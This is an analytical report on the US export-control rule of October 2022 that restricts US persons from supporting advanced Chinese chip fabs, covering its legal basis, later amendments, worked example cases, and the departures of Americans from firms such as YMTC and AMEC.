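# The US persons restriction of October 2022 and the departure of Americans from Chinese chip firms

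## Why the United States restricted people as well as equipment

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2022), or BIS, the US Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces most export controls, released a rule on 7 October of that year to limit China's access to advanced chips and the means of making them. Most of the rule covered goods, but one part, in force from 12 October, required "US persons", including American citizens and green-card holders anywhere in the world, to get a licence before helping Chinese factories make advanced chips, even with equipment that US export law did not otherwise control. Americans in Chinese chip firms had five days to work out whether their jobs now needed a licence, and press reports of departures soon followed.

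### Tools and the engineers who keep them running

Owners of fabs, the factories that make chips on silicon wafers, buy most of their machinery from outside suppliers. In *Protecting the Foundation* (2025), Chris McGuire, who had worked on export control policy at the White House and the State Department, urged a House subcommittee to tighten the controls. He put the machines at 70 to 80 per cent of the capital cost of an advanced fab and said that five companies held 80 to 85 per cent of the world market: Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research in the United States, ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan. Chinese toolmakers had 14 per cent of their home market in 2023. McGuire judged that a fab with only Chinese tools could probably make only the kind of chip that first went on sale in 2004.

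Chipmaking machines need specialists to install and maintain them. The trade publication 3D InCites describes how, about 35 years ago, a large team of engineers travelled with each new system to install it, train the local staff and tune the process at the customer's site, and more flew out from the factory when something broke. According to TrendForce's *USMCA Enters Annual Review*, the machines that print, etch and coat wafers need calibration, replacement parts, software updates and repairs for as long as they run.

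A supplier that refuses to ship new machines stops a fab from growing but leaves its installed machines running. Refusing to service those machines wears down what the fab already has, and TrendForce thinks this effect may be the more persistent of the two. Chinese fabs can stockpile spare parts or hire other repairers, but outsiders struggle to replace precision components, proprietary software and the settings that make a process work. In the rule's first days, Martijn Rasser of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, similarly predicted in an interview with the Washington Post that the ban on American support would lead to "a degradation over time" in China's abilities (Whalen, *Western suppliers cut ties with Chinese chipmakers as U.S. curbs bite*).

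That forecast assumes that nobody else does the work. Three years later McGuire testified that firms from allied countries still kept staff on site at advanced Chinese fabs, and that the fabs had kept operating and adding capacity. The American rule has therefore tested only the effect of withdrawing American servicing. The weakest point may be servicing by the Dutch company ASML. McGuire thought that China probably could not keep its deep-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto wafers, running without it. *Washington's Overlooked Leverage Over China's Chip Ambitions* (Chiu, 2026) puts the number of these machines that China relies on for advanced chipmaking at just 343. Washington is still debating whether to restrict servicing by allied firms. *The Lithography Loophole* (Fedasiuk and Torres, 2026) recommends limits on ASML's servicing of machines already in Chinese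 fabs, and *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (IO+, 2026) describes a bipartisan bill that would bar the company from both selling and servicing machines in China.

### Where controls on equipment stop

Export controls ordinarily follow the thing. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the body of US rules on exporting civilian and dual-use goods, software and technology, apply to an "item", and an exporter must first ask whether the item is "subject to the EAR". The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* lists the ways in which it can be:

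- The item is in the United States, even if only passing through on its way from one foreign country to another.
- The item is of US origin, wherever in the world it now is.
- The item is foreign-made but contains controlled American parts, software or technology above a set share of its value. For China the share is generally 25 per cent.
- The item is foreign-made but is the "direct product" of specified American technology or software, or comes out of a plant that is itself such a product.

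An item that meets none of these tests is not subject to the EAR. Suppose that in 2022 a Dutch company built a machine worth $10 million, that $2 million of the value came from controlled American parts, and that no direct-product rule applied. The American share was 20 per cent, below the 25 per cent then allowed, so the company could ship the machine to China without a licence from BIS. (BIS has since abolished this allowance for certain chipmaking tools.) The controls on items did not restrict Americans who worked with the machine either. An American salesman could sell it, an American executive at the Chinese fab could approve the purchase, and an American engineer could fly in to repair it. The same was true of a Japanese machine, or of a Chinese one with no American content.

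American companies with factories abroad made the gap wider. SemiAnalysis' *Fab Whack-A-Mole* describes an etching chamber needed for the newest generation of transistors. Lam Research could not export it to China from its US factories, but it could legally sell the same chamber from its plant in Malaysia to an advanced Chinese fab, provided that no US person took part in making, selling, installing or servicing it. The item controls did not cover that sale, so its legality depended on the nationality and location of the staff involved. McGuire recounts that in December 2024 the United States moved against such sales by extending its item controls to many more foreign-made tools, though with an exemption for 33 allied countries.

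The legal authority for a control on persons depends on who is acting, so the government does not have to trace parts and technology through a supply chain. But a company can still carry on if it can staff the job entirely with non-Americans outside the United States.

### Who counts as a US person

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *FAQs for Interim Final Rule* (2022) define a US person in three parts. The first covers US citizens, permanent residents (green-card holders), and "protected individuals", an immigration-law category that includes refugees. They are US persons wherever they live, so the definition includes an American who has lived in Wuhan for twenty years. The second part covers companies and other bodies organised under US law, together with their foreign branches, which are legally part of the same company. A subsidiary that Lam incorporates under Malaysian law is a separate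 company and falls outside this part, though the first part still covers any Americans on its staff.

The third category of US person is "any person in the United States". A Dutch or Taiwanese engineer working in Arizona on a temporary visa is a US person while there, but not after returning home. Companies took this category seriously from the start. Whalen reported that when ASML told its US employees to stop serving Chinese customers, the order covered foreign nationals living in the United States as well as citizens and green-card holders.

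The guidance also treats each building as a separate fab. If a company makes 14-nanometre chips in one building and older 28-nanometre chips in the next, only the first building is restricted. If it makes both in the same building, the whole building is restricted. Plants that only assemble, test or package finished chips are not covered, because their work does not change how advanced the chip is. An engineer's legal position could therefore depend on which building they worked in.

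### Controls on Americans before 2022

BIS had a precedent for licensing people when it wrote this rule. Section 744.6 of the EAR had long restricted what Americans could do for foreign weapons programmes, using the same three-part definition of a US person. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Restrictions on certain activities of U.S. persons*, in the version in force until 2021, barred US persons from exporting an item without a licence if they knew it would go into nuclear explosives or missiles in listed countries, or into chemical or biological weapons anywhere. Another clause covered work that involved no export, barring any contract, service or employment that the person knew would "directly assist" a missile programme in a listed country or a chemical or biological weapons programme anywhere. A third barred taking part in the design or construction of a whole plant for chemical-weapons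 precursors outside a group of partner countries.

Congress put this kind of control into statute with the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), under which BIS now issues the EAR. The act directs the President to control US persons' activities connected with nuclear explosive devices, missiles, chemical or biological weapons, plants for chemical-weapons precursors, foreign maritime nuclear projects, and foreign military intelligence services. BIS carried out part of this directive in its January 2021 rule, *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls and Controls on Specific Activities*. The main change was to require a licence for Americans supporting military-intelligence bodies in China, Russia, Venezuela and a group of embargoed or terrorism-listed countries.

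Three drafting changes in the same document mattered more for the October 2022 restriction. BIS replaced the words "export" and "reexport" with "shipping" and "transmitting" to make clear that the section covered foreign items not subject to the EAR. It broadened the section from activity that "will directly assist" a forbidden end use to activity that "will support" one. It also replaced the term "use", which the EAR define as operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul and refurbishing all together, with a list in which any one of those acts was enough. Under the old wording, an American who only repaired equipment did not trigger a control on "use". By the spring of 2021, section 744.6 could already cover Americans who repaired a foreign machine abroad, if they knew the work would support a weapons programme or a military-intelligence service.

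### What changed in October 2022

The new rule extended the existing controls on US persons to a commercial industry. Chinese fabs that make advanced processors and memory sell into the market for phones, computers and servers, and an American who worked for one had no particular reason to suspect a link to missiles. Not knowing of any weapons use was a defence under the old controls, but the new rule required a licence even without that knowledge. In most cases, it applied if the American knew that the equipment was for making chips at a Chinese fab of the restricted kind.

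BIS restricted US persons through its existing power to issue an "is-informed" notice, which it uses to tell a firm or the public that a stated activity needs a licence because it *could* involve support for a forbidden end use. None of the six categories in ECRA mentions commercial chipmaking, so BIS treated help for an advanced fab as possible help for weapons of mass destruction. Critics dispute whether this was legal.

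The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) justified the restriction by citing China's policy of military-civil fusion, a state strategy to remove the barriers separating civilian research and business from the armed forces and defence industry. BIS reasoned that controls on Americans generally apply only when the person knows that the work contributes to a weapon. Because military-civil fusion makes it harder to tell which items are for weapons and which are for ordinary customers, fewer Americans would have that knowledge, and the controls would weaken. BIS therefore based the restriction on what a fab can make, because the fastest and densest chips serve the heavy computing needed to model nuclear explosions and simulate missiles. It also cited a 2021 US intelligence assessment that China intended to at least double its nuclear stockpile within a decade.

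The strongest part of the argument is that advanced chips are plainly useful for weapons design and that an engineer servicing a machine cannot see where each wafer ends up. The case against the fabs themselves is weaker. BIS stated that China was developing and producing advanced chips for weapons systems, but the detailed cases it cited concern organisations that design or use chips. The clearest is the National University of Defense Technology, which used American processors to build two supercomputers that the US government believed were being used for work on nuclear explosives. Neither SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, nor the memory maker YMTC is among the 28 Chinese organisations that BIS singled out in the rule for tighter treatment.

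Officials also had a broader aim, which Thea Kendler, who ran export administration at BIS, described to companies in *Written Presentation of Assistant Secretary Thea D. Rozman Kendler* (Kendler, 2022). She said the United States had previously been content with a relative advantage in foundational technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips, and would now seek "as large of a lead as possible". Her main illustration was military uses of artificial intelligence, and she also mentioned surveillance and disinformation. This aim explains a restriction on a whole class of fabs more easily than the search for hidden weapons work does, though ECRA's provisions on US persons refer to weapons and military intelligence.

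The restriction on people was part of a package. From 7 October exporters needed a licence to send China certain advanced chipmaking machines, to send any item subject to the EAR to a fab making advanced chips there, or to supply Chinese firms with items for building chipmaking equipment. From 21 October further controls covered high-performance chips, computers containing them, and goods bound for Chinese supercomputers, and new direct-product rules extended several of these controls to items made abroad. The same rules covered more foreign-made goods destined for the 28 organisations, all of which were already on the Entity List of foreign bodies to which exports need a licence. The US persons restriction applied to the same factories as the ban on supplying advanced fabs, and covered goods and servicing that the ban could not reach. BIS expected it to create little paperwork. It forecast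 1,600 extra licence applications a year from the controls on advanced chips and computers, and five from the first activity on its list for US persons, not counting anyone who stopped work.

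## What the rule requires of a US person

The restriction on people, section 744.6(c)(2) of the EAR, requires US persons to get a licence before they do certain acts with certain items, in most cases for a certain kind of fab. Whether a job needs a licence depends on each of these elements. The rule does not ban Americans from working for Chinese chip firms.

### The act, the item and the fab

In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security required a US person to get a licence to ship, transmit or transfer an item to or within China, to facilitate such a shipment or transfer, or to service an item. A transfer can take place entirely inside China, so the sale of a Shanghai-made machine to a fab in Wuhan counts.

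Section 744.6(c)(2) covered only items not subject to the EAR, because section 744.23 already restricted supplies of items that were. This has an odd result for repairs. Read literally, section 744.6(c)(2) requires an American who repairs a Dutch machine to get a licence for the labour itself. But an American who repairs a machine made in California and lawfully shipped to the fab needs a licence only for the parts, software or technical know-how used in the repair.

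The original text spread these acts over nine clauses, which come down to three branches:

| Branch | Item not subject to the EAR | Chinese fab | What the US person knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced fab | Any item at all | Makes advanced-node chips | The item will help to develop or produce chips at such a fab |
| Unknown fab | Equipment, materials, software or technology that matches the electronics section of the US control list | Any fab | The item will help to develop or produce chips there, but not whether the fab makes advanced-node chips |
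| Advanced tool | Specified advanced chipmaking tools, with their software and technology | Any, or none | Nothing about the end use or end user |

A fab counted as advanced in 2022 if it made any of the following:

- logic chips (processors) with non-planar transistors, which rise above the surface of the wafer, or at a production node of 16/14 nanometres or less
- NAND memory, the kind that stores files in phones and drives, with 128 layers or more
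- DRAM, a computer's working memory, with a half-pitch of 18 nanometres or less

Half-pitch measures how tightly a chipmaker packs the memory cells. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did not at first say how to calculate it, but later adopted an industry method (BIS, 2023). The method divides the cell's area by a factor of 4, 6 or 8, depending on the design, and takes the square root. A cell of 1,944 square nanometres with a factor of 6 has a half-pitch of √(1,944 ÷ 6) = 18 nanometres, just inside the limit. BIS has since moved to a density threshold for DRAM.

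The unknown-fab branch reverses the usual role of knowledge, because not knowing what a fab makes can trigger the licence requirement. Suppose an American sells a Japanese etching machine to a Chinese fab, and the machine matches an entry on the control list but is not one of the specified advanced tools. The sale needs no licence under this passage if the American knows that the fab makes only 28-nanometre chips, but it needs one if the American does not know what the fab makes. The seller therefore has to find out or apply for a licence. Companies asked BIS to publish a list of the fabs it had in mind. BIS replied that it would add more firms to the Entity List but that exporters would still have to do their own checks.

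For the restriction on advanced tools, BIS created a new control-list entry in 2022 covering certain machines that deposit very thin layers of metals such as cobalt and tungsten. US persons needed a licence to ship or service equivalent foreign machines anywhere in China, even at a fab making older types of chips.

### Licences and penalties

The EAR contain standing permissions, called licence exceptions, that let exporters skip an application. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) made none of them available for work connected with a fab. It also set a presumption of denial, under which it refuses a licence unless the applicant shows a strong reason to grant it. For plants in China belonging to companies headquartered in the United States, or in the allied and partner countries of Country Groups A:5 and A:6, BIS would instead review applications case by case, weighing the level of the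 technology, the customers and the company's compliance plans.

BIS's forecast of five extra licence applications a year did not cover facilitating and servicing, for which it gave no separate figure. Its estimates for the individual parts of the October package add up to 1,685 applications, and it put the total at 1,700, which leaves about 15 for the other eight clauses. Few people had reason to apply for a licence that BIS expected to refuse.

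Under ECRA, as Congress passed it in 2018, a wilful violation carries a fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison. BIS can also impose a civil penalty of up to $300,000 (adjusted for inflation) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, and can bar the offender from exporting.

### The guidance of 28 October 2022

The word "facilitating" worried people whose work was only indirectly connected to a sale. Sixteen days after the restriction took effect, the Bureau of Industry and Security published guidance that narrowed it. Under the guidance, it applied to people who authorise a shipment or transfer to an advanced fab, deliver the item or service it. It did not cover clerical and administrative staff who arrange shipping, prepare financial documents or otherwise carry out somebody else's decision. It also did not cover development or production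 work not directly related to providing or servicing specific items for the fab.

BIS's clerical exclusion did not apply where there was evidence that the person knew of a violation. It also covered only the two branches of the rule that depend on a fab, so a clerk who handled paperwork for one of the specified advanced tools could not rely on it. The guidance did not narrow the older controls on support for weapons programmes and military intelligence.

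BIS said it expected a US person to check public information about the fab, the capability of the item, proprietary market data and the customer's statement about end use. A US person could also ask BIS for an opinion on a particular fab.

A year later, in reply to public comments, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) defined facilitating as making a shipment easier "by helping to bring about" the result. Computer support, human resources, order processing and invoicing did not count if clerical staff did them only to carry out a decision-maker's choice. Management oversight did count if it involved deciding on shipments that needed a licence. For senior executives, BIS would consider what they knew or should have known. It warned that a company might break the rules by withholding information from an executive to avoid the licence requirement.

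### The amendments since 2023

BIS extended the controls to Macau in January 2023. A larger revision followed that October and took effect on 17 November. BIS merged the nine clauses into three, moved the chip thresholds into a single definition of "advanced-node integrated circuits", and stated that the restriction applies only if the US person knows that the activity fits one of the descriptions. It also clarified that servicing includes installation.

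Two of the changes narrowed the restriction. The 2022 text covered any advanced fab in China, but the Bureau of Industry and Security limited the advanced-fab and unknown-fab branches to facilities of companies headquartered in China or Macau, so those branches no longer covered the Chinese plants of South Korean and Taiwanese chipmakers. The bureau also stopped requiring a licence to service a specified advanced tool at a fab that makes only older chips. Another change widened the restriction by adding certain machines for etching, lithography and cleaning wafers to the list of advanced tools.

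Under the most important change, section 744.6(c)(2) no longer applies to individuals who work for a company headquartered in the United States or in an A:5 or A:6 country, unless an entity from China or another arms-embargoed country owns a majority of the company. The exclusion also covers foreigners who count as US persons while in the United States. It depends on which company the work is for, so a freelance American engineer can work for a Dutch company without a licence under this provision but needs one to do the same job for a Chinese company.

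BIS said it wanted the exclusion to remove a reason for firms not to hire Americans, in fields where allied governments had controls of their own or might adopt them. A commenter had pointed out that no ally had told its citizens that helping an advanced Chinese fab could count as support for weapons of mass destruction. The 2022 text had therefore put Americans at a disadvantage against Dutch and Japanese colleagues, who could do the same repairs. The exclusion ended that disadvantage within allied firms but also eased the pressure on Chinese fabs. From November 2023, an allied toolmaker could send Americans to service its machines there if its own government allowed the work.

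In April 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2024) added masks for extreme-ultraviolet lithography to the list of advanced tools. The Bureau said it had left them out by mistake. It also set case-by-case review for less sensitive chips and computers, and for cases where an uncontrolled item would do the same job as the restricted one. The October 2023 rule had offered a presumption of approval in some cases where such a substitute existed.

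By the start of 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) was relying more heavily on controls over items. It had extended those controls to foreign-made tools in December 2024, and it later refined the extension (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). For many tools going to an advanced Chinese logic or DRAM fab, a single American chip can make the tool subject to the EAR, unless an exemption for allied countries applies. The item controls then apply to the tool instead of section 744.6(c)(2), and they bind Dutch, Japanese and Chinese suppliers as well as Americans.

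The version of the Code of Federal Regulations' *Restrictions on specific activities of "U.S. persons"* in force in August 2026 dates from January 2025. It extends the three branches to all the arms-embargoed countries of Country Group D:5, and coverage can now depend on where a fab's ultimate parent company is headquartered as well as on the fab's owner. It also turns most of the October 2022 guidance into regulation. The clerical exclusion now covers all three branches, and the caveat about knowing of a violation was removed. The presumption of denial remains for China.

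The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued another large chip rule on 19 November 2026. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) deals mainly with foreign data centres that supply computing power to Chinese companies, and adds a new section, 744.24. Neither the rule's summary nor the list of changes in the law firm Morrison Foerster's client briefing, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), describes a change to section 744.6. The January 2025 wording therefore appears to be still in force.

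### Five people under the old text and the new

In October 2022, an American engineer employed by ASML in the Netherlands needed a licence to repair a Dutch machine at an advanced Chinese fab, even though the machine was not subject to the EAR. Servicing was a listed act, and the employer's nationality made no difference. Today the same engineer needs no licence under section 744.6(c)(2), because ASML has its headquarters in an A:5 country.

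The answer is less certain if the engineer works for an American subsidiary of ASML. A company organised under US law is itself a US person, and the exclusion in the Code of Federal Regulations covers only "natural" persons, meaning human beings. The subsidiary may therefore need a licence to send the engineer even if the engineer is free to go. BIS made this less clear in 2023 when it told a commenter that the exclusion was "for companies" with headquarters in qualifying countries, which does not match the regulation's text.

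Item controls still matter to this engineer. A spare part from the United States needs a licence before it can go to the fab. The machine itself may also be subject to the EAR. The Bureau of Industry and Security applies the EAR to certain immersion lithography machines going to advanced logic fabs if they contain any American content, but it drops this stricter test if the exporting country controls the machine itself. The Netherlands has controlled these machines since 9 September 2024, so licensing them is largely up to the Dutch authorities.

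The American head of a Chinese toolmaker, by contrast, needed a licence in 2022 to approve the sale of a Chinese-made machine to the same fab, and still needs one now, because approving the sale counts as authorising a transfer. The 2023 exclusion does not apply because the employer is Chinese. The executive can leave the decision to a colleague who is not a US person, since the Bureau of Industry and Security has said that US persons may comply by "simply excluding themselves" from restricted activities. That is easy for a regional sales manager, but much harder for a chief executive whose job is to approve the company's largest sales. If the machine contains enough American parts or technology to be subject to the EAR, the company needs a licence no matter who approves the sale.

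The toolmaker's American accountant, who prepares the invoice for that sale, probably needed no licence even in 2022. For the first sixteen days, the accountant had only the undefined word "facilitating" as a guide. The guidance of 28 October then listed the preparation of financial documents as an example of excluded work, unless there was evidence that the accountant knew of a violation. An accountant who knew that the American boss had approved the sale without a licence could not safely rely on that exclusion. The current text excludes the accountant's work without that condition. A finance director who helps decide whether the sale goes ahead would need a licence under either text, because making that decision is not clerical work.

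A Chinese citizen in Arizona on a temporary visa is a US person while in the United States. If this engineer connects remotely to the fab to find and fix faults in a Japanese machine, the work is servicing, and in 2022 it needed a licence under section 744.6(c)(2). Today the exclusion applies if the engineer works for a Japanese toolmaker, but not if the employer is the fab or a Chinese service company.

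Even the engineer with a Japanese employer needs a licence under the item controls to send software or technical information for the repair from Arizona to an advanced Chinese fab, unless it is already public or otherwise outside the EAR. The EAR apply because the material is in the United States, and sending it to China is an export. The technology remains controlled even if the engineer moves back to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security has warned that anyone who acquired controlled technology or source code in the United States may need a licence to release it to Chinese nationals later.

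The rule is hardest to apply to an American process engineer employed by the fab itself. Process engineers set the temperature, pressure and timing of each production step and study finished wafers to find out why chips fail. This work is central to advanced chip production, but it does not clearly count as shipping, facilitating a shipment or servicing.

In October 2022, an engineer could reasonably have concluded that drawing a salary from the fab for such a job was enough to require a licence. BIS announced that it was restricting activities that "support" the production of advanced chips, and the general definition of support in section 744.6(b) includes performing "any contract, service, or employment" that the person knows may assist a forbidden end use.

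The employment clause refers only to the weapons and military-intelligence uses listed in section 744.6(b). Section 744.6(c)(2) has its own list of acts, which does not mention employment. The guidance of 28 October supports this reading, because it leaves out production work that is not directly related to providing or servicing specific items. When a commenter asked whether the employment clause applied to advanced fabs, the Bureau of Industry and Security answered that its guidance was meant to be "exhaustive" for section 744.6(c)(2). The current text contains a similar exclusion. The better view is that a job at an advanced Chinese fab does not need a licence under these provisions merely because it is a job there.

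The engineer still risks breaking the rule in everyday work. Recalibrating a Dutch machine after a fault or helping to install a new one could count as servicing. Approving an order for Japanese chemicals counts as authorising a shipment. Know-how counts as an item, so an engineer who brings a production recipe from a previous employer in Taiwan may be transmitting one. If the recipe came from the United States, the item controls apply instead. The 2023 exclusion does not protect the engineer, because the employer is Chinese. If the engineer learns that the fab's chips are going into missiles or to a Chinese military-intelligence body, section 744.6(b) applies directly, and continuing in the job can itself require a licence.

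## How toolmakers and Chinese chip firms responded

Toolmakers and Chinese chip firms began taking Americans off jobs within days of the rule's release on 7 October 2022. BIS published guidance narrowing the restriction on 28 October, after most of the reported withdrawals. Company statements and stock-exchange filings document some of what happened, and much of the rest comes from reporters' anonymous sources.

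### The toolmakers

Asia Times, citing the Taiwanese website TechNews, reported that American engineers from KLA, Lam Research and Tokyo Electron had started leaving Chinese fabs the weekend after the rule came out.

ASML's response is the best documented. On 12 October, the day the restriction took effect, an internal email from the company's US managers circulated on social media. The managers told US employees to stop servicing, shipping to or supporting "any customers in China until further notice". In a Bloomberg story carried by TechCentral, Monique Mols, ASML's head of corporate communications, said the email was genuine but not meant for outsiders. She described the order as a precaution while ASML assessed the rule.

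eeNews Europe printed a longer extract, in which the managers wrote that the rule prohibited "certain services to advanced fabs in China". Their order therefore went further than their own reading of the law, because they did not yet know which fabs counted as advanced. The email went to staff in the United States, including foreign nationals living there. What ASML told its American employees in the Netherlands and China is less clear, though the rule covered them too until BIS exempted Americans working for allied firms in 2023.

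A week later ASML's chief financial officer, Roger Dassen, called the direct effect of the American measures "fairly limited", because ASML was a European company that used little US technology. It could keep shipping its less advanced machines to China from Europe. The chief executive, Peter Wennink, put the indirect effect at about 5 per cent of the company's backlog of undelivered orders. Bloomberg's *ASML Sees ‘Fairly Limited’ Impact From Latest US Curbs on China* (2022) reports both statements. Wennink's estimate covered all the October measures, so it does not measure what ASML lost by standing down its American staff.

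The evidence about the American toolmakers comes mostly from anonymous sources. *US Chip Suppliers Pull Back From China's Yangtze Memory*, a Bloomberg story on TTNews, cites unnamed people as saying that Applied Materials, KLA and Lam had started or were preparing to withdraw employees from YMTC. The Wall Street Journal reported that KLA and Lam were withdrawing dozens of support staff and had paused upgrades to YMTC's machines, according to SupplyChainBrain's *U.S. Suppliers Halt Operations at Top Chinese Memory Chip Maker*. eeNews Europe went further, repeating a report that Lam had pulled all its support staff out of Chinese fabs, and Fudzilla wrote that the three companies had suspended sales and service to chipmakers in China. The only figure Applied Materials gave was for lost sales, about $400 million in one quarter, which it attributed to the export restrictions in general.

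The broadest of these suspensions probably did not last. Lawyers told Whalen that Western companies commonly stop all exports when new American restrictions appear, then resume some after working out what the rules mean. Fortune (2025) reported that China had become a significant part of the American toolmakers' revenue by early 2025.

For much of the work American firms did at YMTC, the new item controls were a bigger reason to leave than the restriction on people. The controls covered what their engineers needed to service American-built machines, so KLA and Lam would have had to curtail their work there even if BIS had never restricted US persons. The restriction on people mattered more for foreign-built machines, including ASML's and those that American companies made in plants abroad.

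### The Americans in Chinese firms

In October 2022 the Wall Street Journal used company filings and websites to identify at least 43 senior executives with American citizenship at 16 listed Chinese chip companies. They ranged from vice-presidents to chief executives and board chairmen. Almost all had worked for years in Silicon Valley before moving to China's chip industry, according to Mezha's summary of the findings. Nikkei Asia estimated that the rule could affect hundreds of executives and professionals, a figure Fortune (2022) repeated.

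Both figures cover people who might have had to change something, rather than people known to have left. The Journal's figure leaves out unlisted companies, such as YMTC, and green-card holders, to whom the rule applied equally. Evertiq names two green-card holders, the chief executive of the toolmaker Kingsemi and a deputy director of GigaDevice.

The figures are also too broad because they include Americans at companies that do not run fabs, such as GigaDevice, which designs memory chips. Cao, in *US citizens at Chinese chip firms caught in the middle*, also found dozens of American executives by reading the published profiles of listed companies, several of which design chips or make equipment. An American at a design firm needed a licence only for the acts listed in the rule, such as arranging a shipment to an advanced fab. Cao noted at the time that the rule did not mention employment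 but might cover it.

### YMTC

YMTC, based in Wuhan, is the firm most closely associated with departures, but all the reports of them rely on anonymous sources. On 24 October the Financial Times, citing four people close to the company, reported that YMTC had asked American employees in core technical positions to leave. Reuters' *China's YMTC asks core U.S. employees to leave* (2022) repeated the report and added that it was unclear how many citizens and green-card holders would have to go. Several in China had already left. Thubron's *Chinese chipmaker YMTC is asking American employees to leave the company* adds from the newspaper's account that some of those who left had been central to YMTC's advances in NAND memory, and that a senior engineer saw "no other way around" their leaving.

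Four days later, BIS published its narrower guidance. Some of the people YMTC asked to leave could therefore perhaps have kept their jobs legally, possibly with a few duties removed. It is unknown whether any of them came back.

YMTC also had an office in Santa Clara, California, with more than a dozen employees, according to LinkedIn data cited by Mezha. They included a director of engineering and the head of NAND development in the United States. Everyone in that office was a US person, regardless of citizenship.

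The best-known departure came nine days before BIS released the rule. Simon Yang, an American passport holder who had run YMTC since 2016, stepped down as chief executive at a board meeting on 28 September 2022, according to Chinese media reports cited in Fudzilla's *YMTC boss steps down* (2022). Taiwanese outlets reported that Yang had left for personal reasons, but two people quoted by the Financial Times linked the move to American pressure.

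Yang may have left for other reasons. Washington was already weighing sanctions on YMTC, and lawmakers were pressing harder after news that Apple might use its memory in iPhones, according to SCMP's *China's top memory chip maker YMTC replaces CEO*. YMTC's owner, the conglomerate Tsinghua Unigroup, had been through a difficult restructuring followed by arrests, though *Yangtze Memory CEO reportedly leaving post* found no sign that investigators were interested in Yang. The threat of sanctions seems to me a more likely factor than Unigroup's troubles, but no public evidence shows that Yang knew the restriction on US persons was coming.

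Yang did not leave the company at that point either. Liang and Li reported in *RongSemi denies fab halt as YMTC Veteran takes key role* that Yang became deputy chairman and, in September 2025, appeared at another Chinese chipmaker, RongSemi in Ningbo, as head of its technical expert committee.

### Naura and AMEC

Naura, based in Beijing, is one of China's largest makers of chip equipment. Pan's *Tech war* cites an anonymous source who said the company had ordered its American engineers to stop research and development work at once. The order came in an internal notice, according to Communications Today, and Naura did not immediately reply to questions about it.

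A Naura spokesman later gave the Wall Street Journal a milder account, saying the company had told American employees in mainland China to suspend work with customers it believed the restrictions covered, and that they were continuing other tasks. That instruction was closer to what the rule required. Naura may have begun with a blanket order and then relaxed it, or the two accounts may describe different groups of staff.

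AMEC, a Shanghai company whose machines use plasma to etch circuits into wafers, is much better documented because it is listed and publishes the nationality of its senior staff. In October 2022 its founder and chairman, Gerald Yin, and six other top managers and researchers were American citizens. AMEC said that its business was "operating as normal", according to Cao's *China chip tool firm AMEC says its business is ‘operating as normal’*. Responding to press reports about share sales, it added that its American executives had received no advance notice of the rule.

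Changes at AMEC came slowly. In 2023 two American directors, Du Zhiyou and Huang Qing, resigned from the board for "personal reasons". Zhang's *Tech war*, citing AMEC's statement, reports that Du stayed on as deputy general manager and a core technical employee, while Huang left the company. A Chinese citizen resigned from the board at the same time, so not every departure was necessarily a response to the US restriction.

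In 2024 AMEC disclosed that two more Americans, Ni Tuqiang and Yang Wei, were no longer "core technical personnel", again for personal reasons. Ni also stopped being a vice-president. Both remained employees, and AMEC told investors that the change would not significantly harm its research or competitiveness (Shen, *China’s top chip equipment maker sees two US executives step aside*).

Yin stayed on as head of AMEC but changed nationality. *China Semiconductor CEO Renounces U.S. Citizenship* (zhangxinyue, 2025) reports that AMEC's 2022 annual report listed Yin as American, the 2023 report left out nationality, and the 2024 report, published in April 2025, listed Yin as Chinese. In January 2026 AMEC disclosed that Yin, then 82, planned to sell a 0.046 per cent stake in the company to pay taxes connected with the change of nationality (Caixin, *From Silicon Valley to Shanghai*, 2026).

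Avoiding the need for a licence to approve sales to advanced fabs would be a practical reason to renounce US citizenship, but the filing explains only the share sale. How AMEC handled such approvals in the meantime is not public.

### Did every American resign overnight?

In mid-October 2022, a Twitter thread widely shared in English translation claimed that every American executive and engineer in Chinese chip manufacturing had resigned in a single day. SemiWiki's *US persons rule ‘paralyzes’ China but will help Taiwan curb poaching* attributes the claim that the industry was "paralyzed overnight" to a Chinese entrepreneur living in the United States. Pandaily reported that another Twitter user had posted chat records suggesting that many large Chinese chipmakers would evacuate their American teams.

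The claim was false. AMEC's American executives were still in their posts, and Naura said that its American staff were still working, but on other tasks. At YMTC, where the evidence of forced departures is strongest, the Financial Times' sources were still saying, well over a week later, that "several" people had left. The thread did reflect the fear of that week, and some people did face the choice it described. One Chinese chip executive told the Financial Times, "You either give up your citizenship or quit your job." The newspaper also reported that Chinese chipmakers were withdrawing job offers and negotiating exits with Americans who would not give up their passports.

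Americans usually had an option besides leaving their jobs or giving up their citizenship. A lawyer quoted by the Chinese outlet IC Views said that they could comply by changing the scope of their work. Of the five Americans at AMEC whose cases are described above, three changed roles and stayed, one changed nationality, and one left. Executives told Pandaily that renouncing citizenship quickly would be hard, because many of them had families and assets in the United States.

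There are no exact figures beyond such cases. Reporters wrote that "dozens" of toolmakers' support staff and "several" of YMTC's own employees left YMTC. Mezha reported that toolmakers suspended engineers while they sought clarity or licences, but I know of no public record of a licence that let a named American keep working for an advanced Chinese fab. ECRA generally keeps licence applications confidential.

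A full count would need information that nobody has to publish. BIS did not require people to report that they had stopped work. As an unlisted company, YMTC had no duty to publish its results, as Yole Group notes, let alone a list of engineers who had left. Listed companies disclose changes among directors and senior technical staff, but they can give "personal reasons" as the only explanation, and AMEC's 2023 report shows that they can omit a person's nationality. An engineer below that level who moved to a permitted job would not appear in these disclosures.

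### YMTC and AMEC since 2022

Analysts expected the departures to hurt YMTC. TrendForce's *If U.S. Intensifies Sanctions, Yangtze Memory's Efforts at Tech Catch Up* (November 2022) said that American staff had played a key role in the company's progress and warned that it might lack the equipment to make its new 232-layer chips. If YMTC could not get past 128 layers, the report said, its efforts to catch up would "come to nothing".

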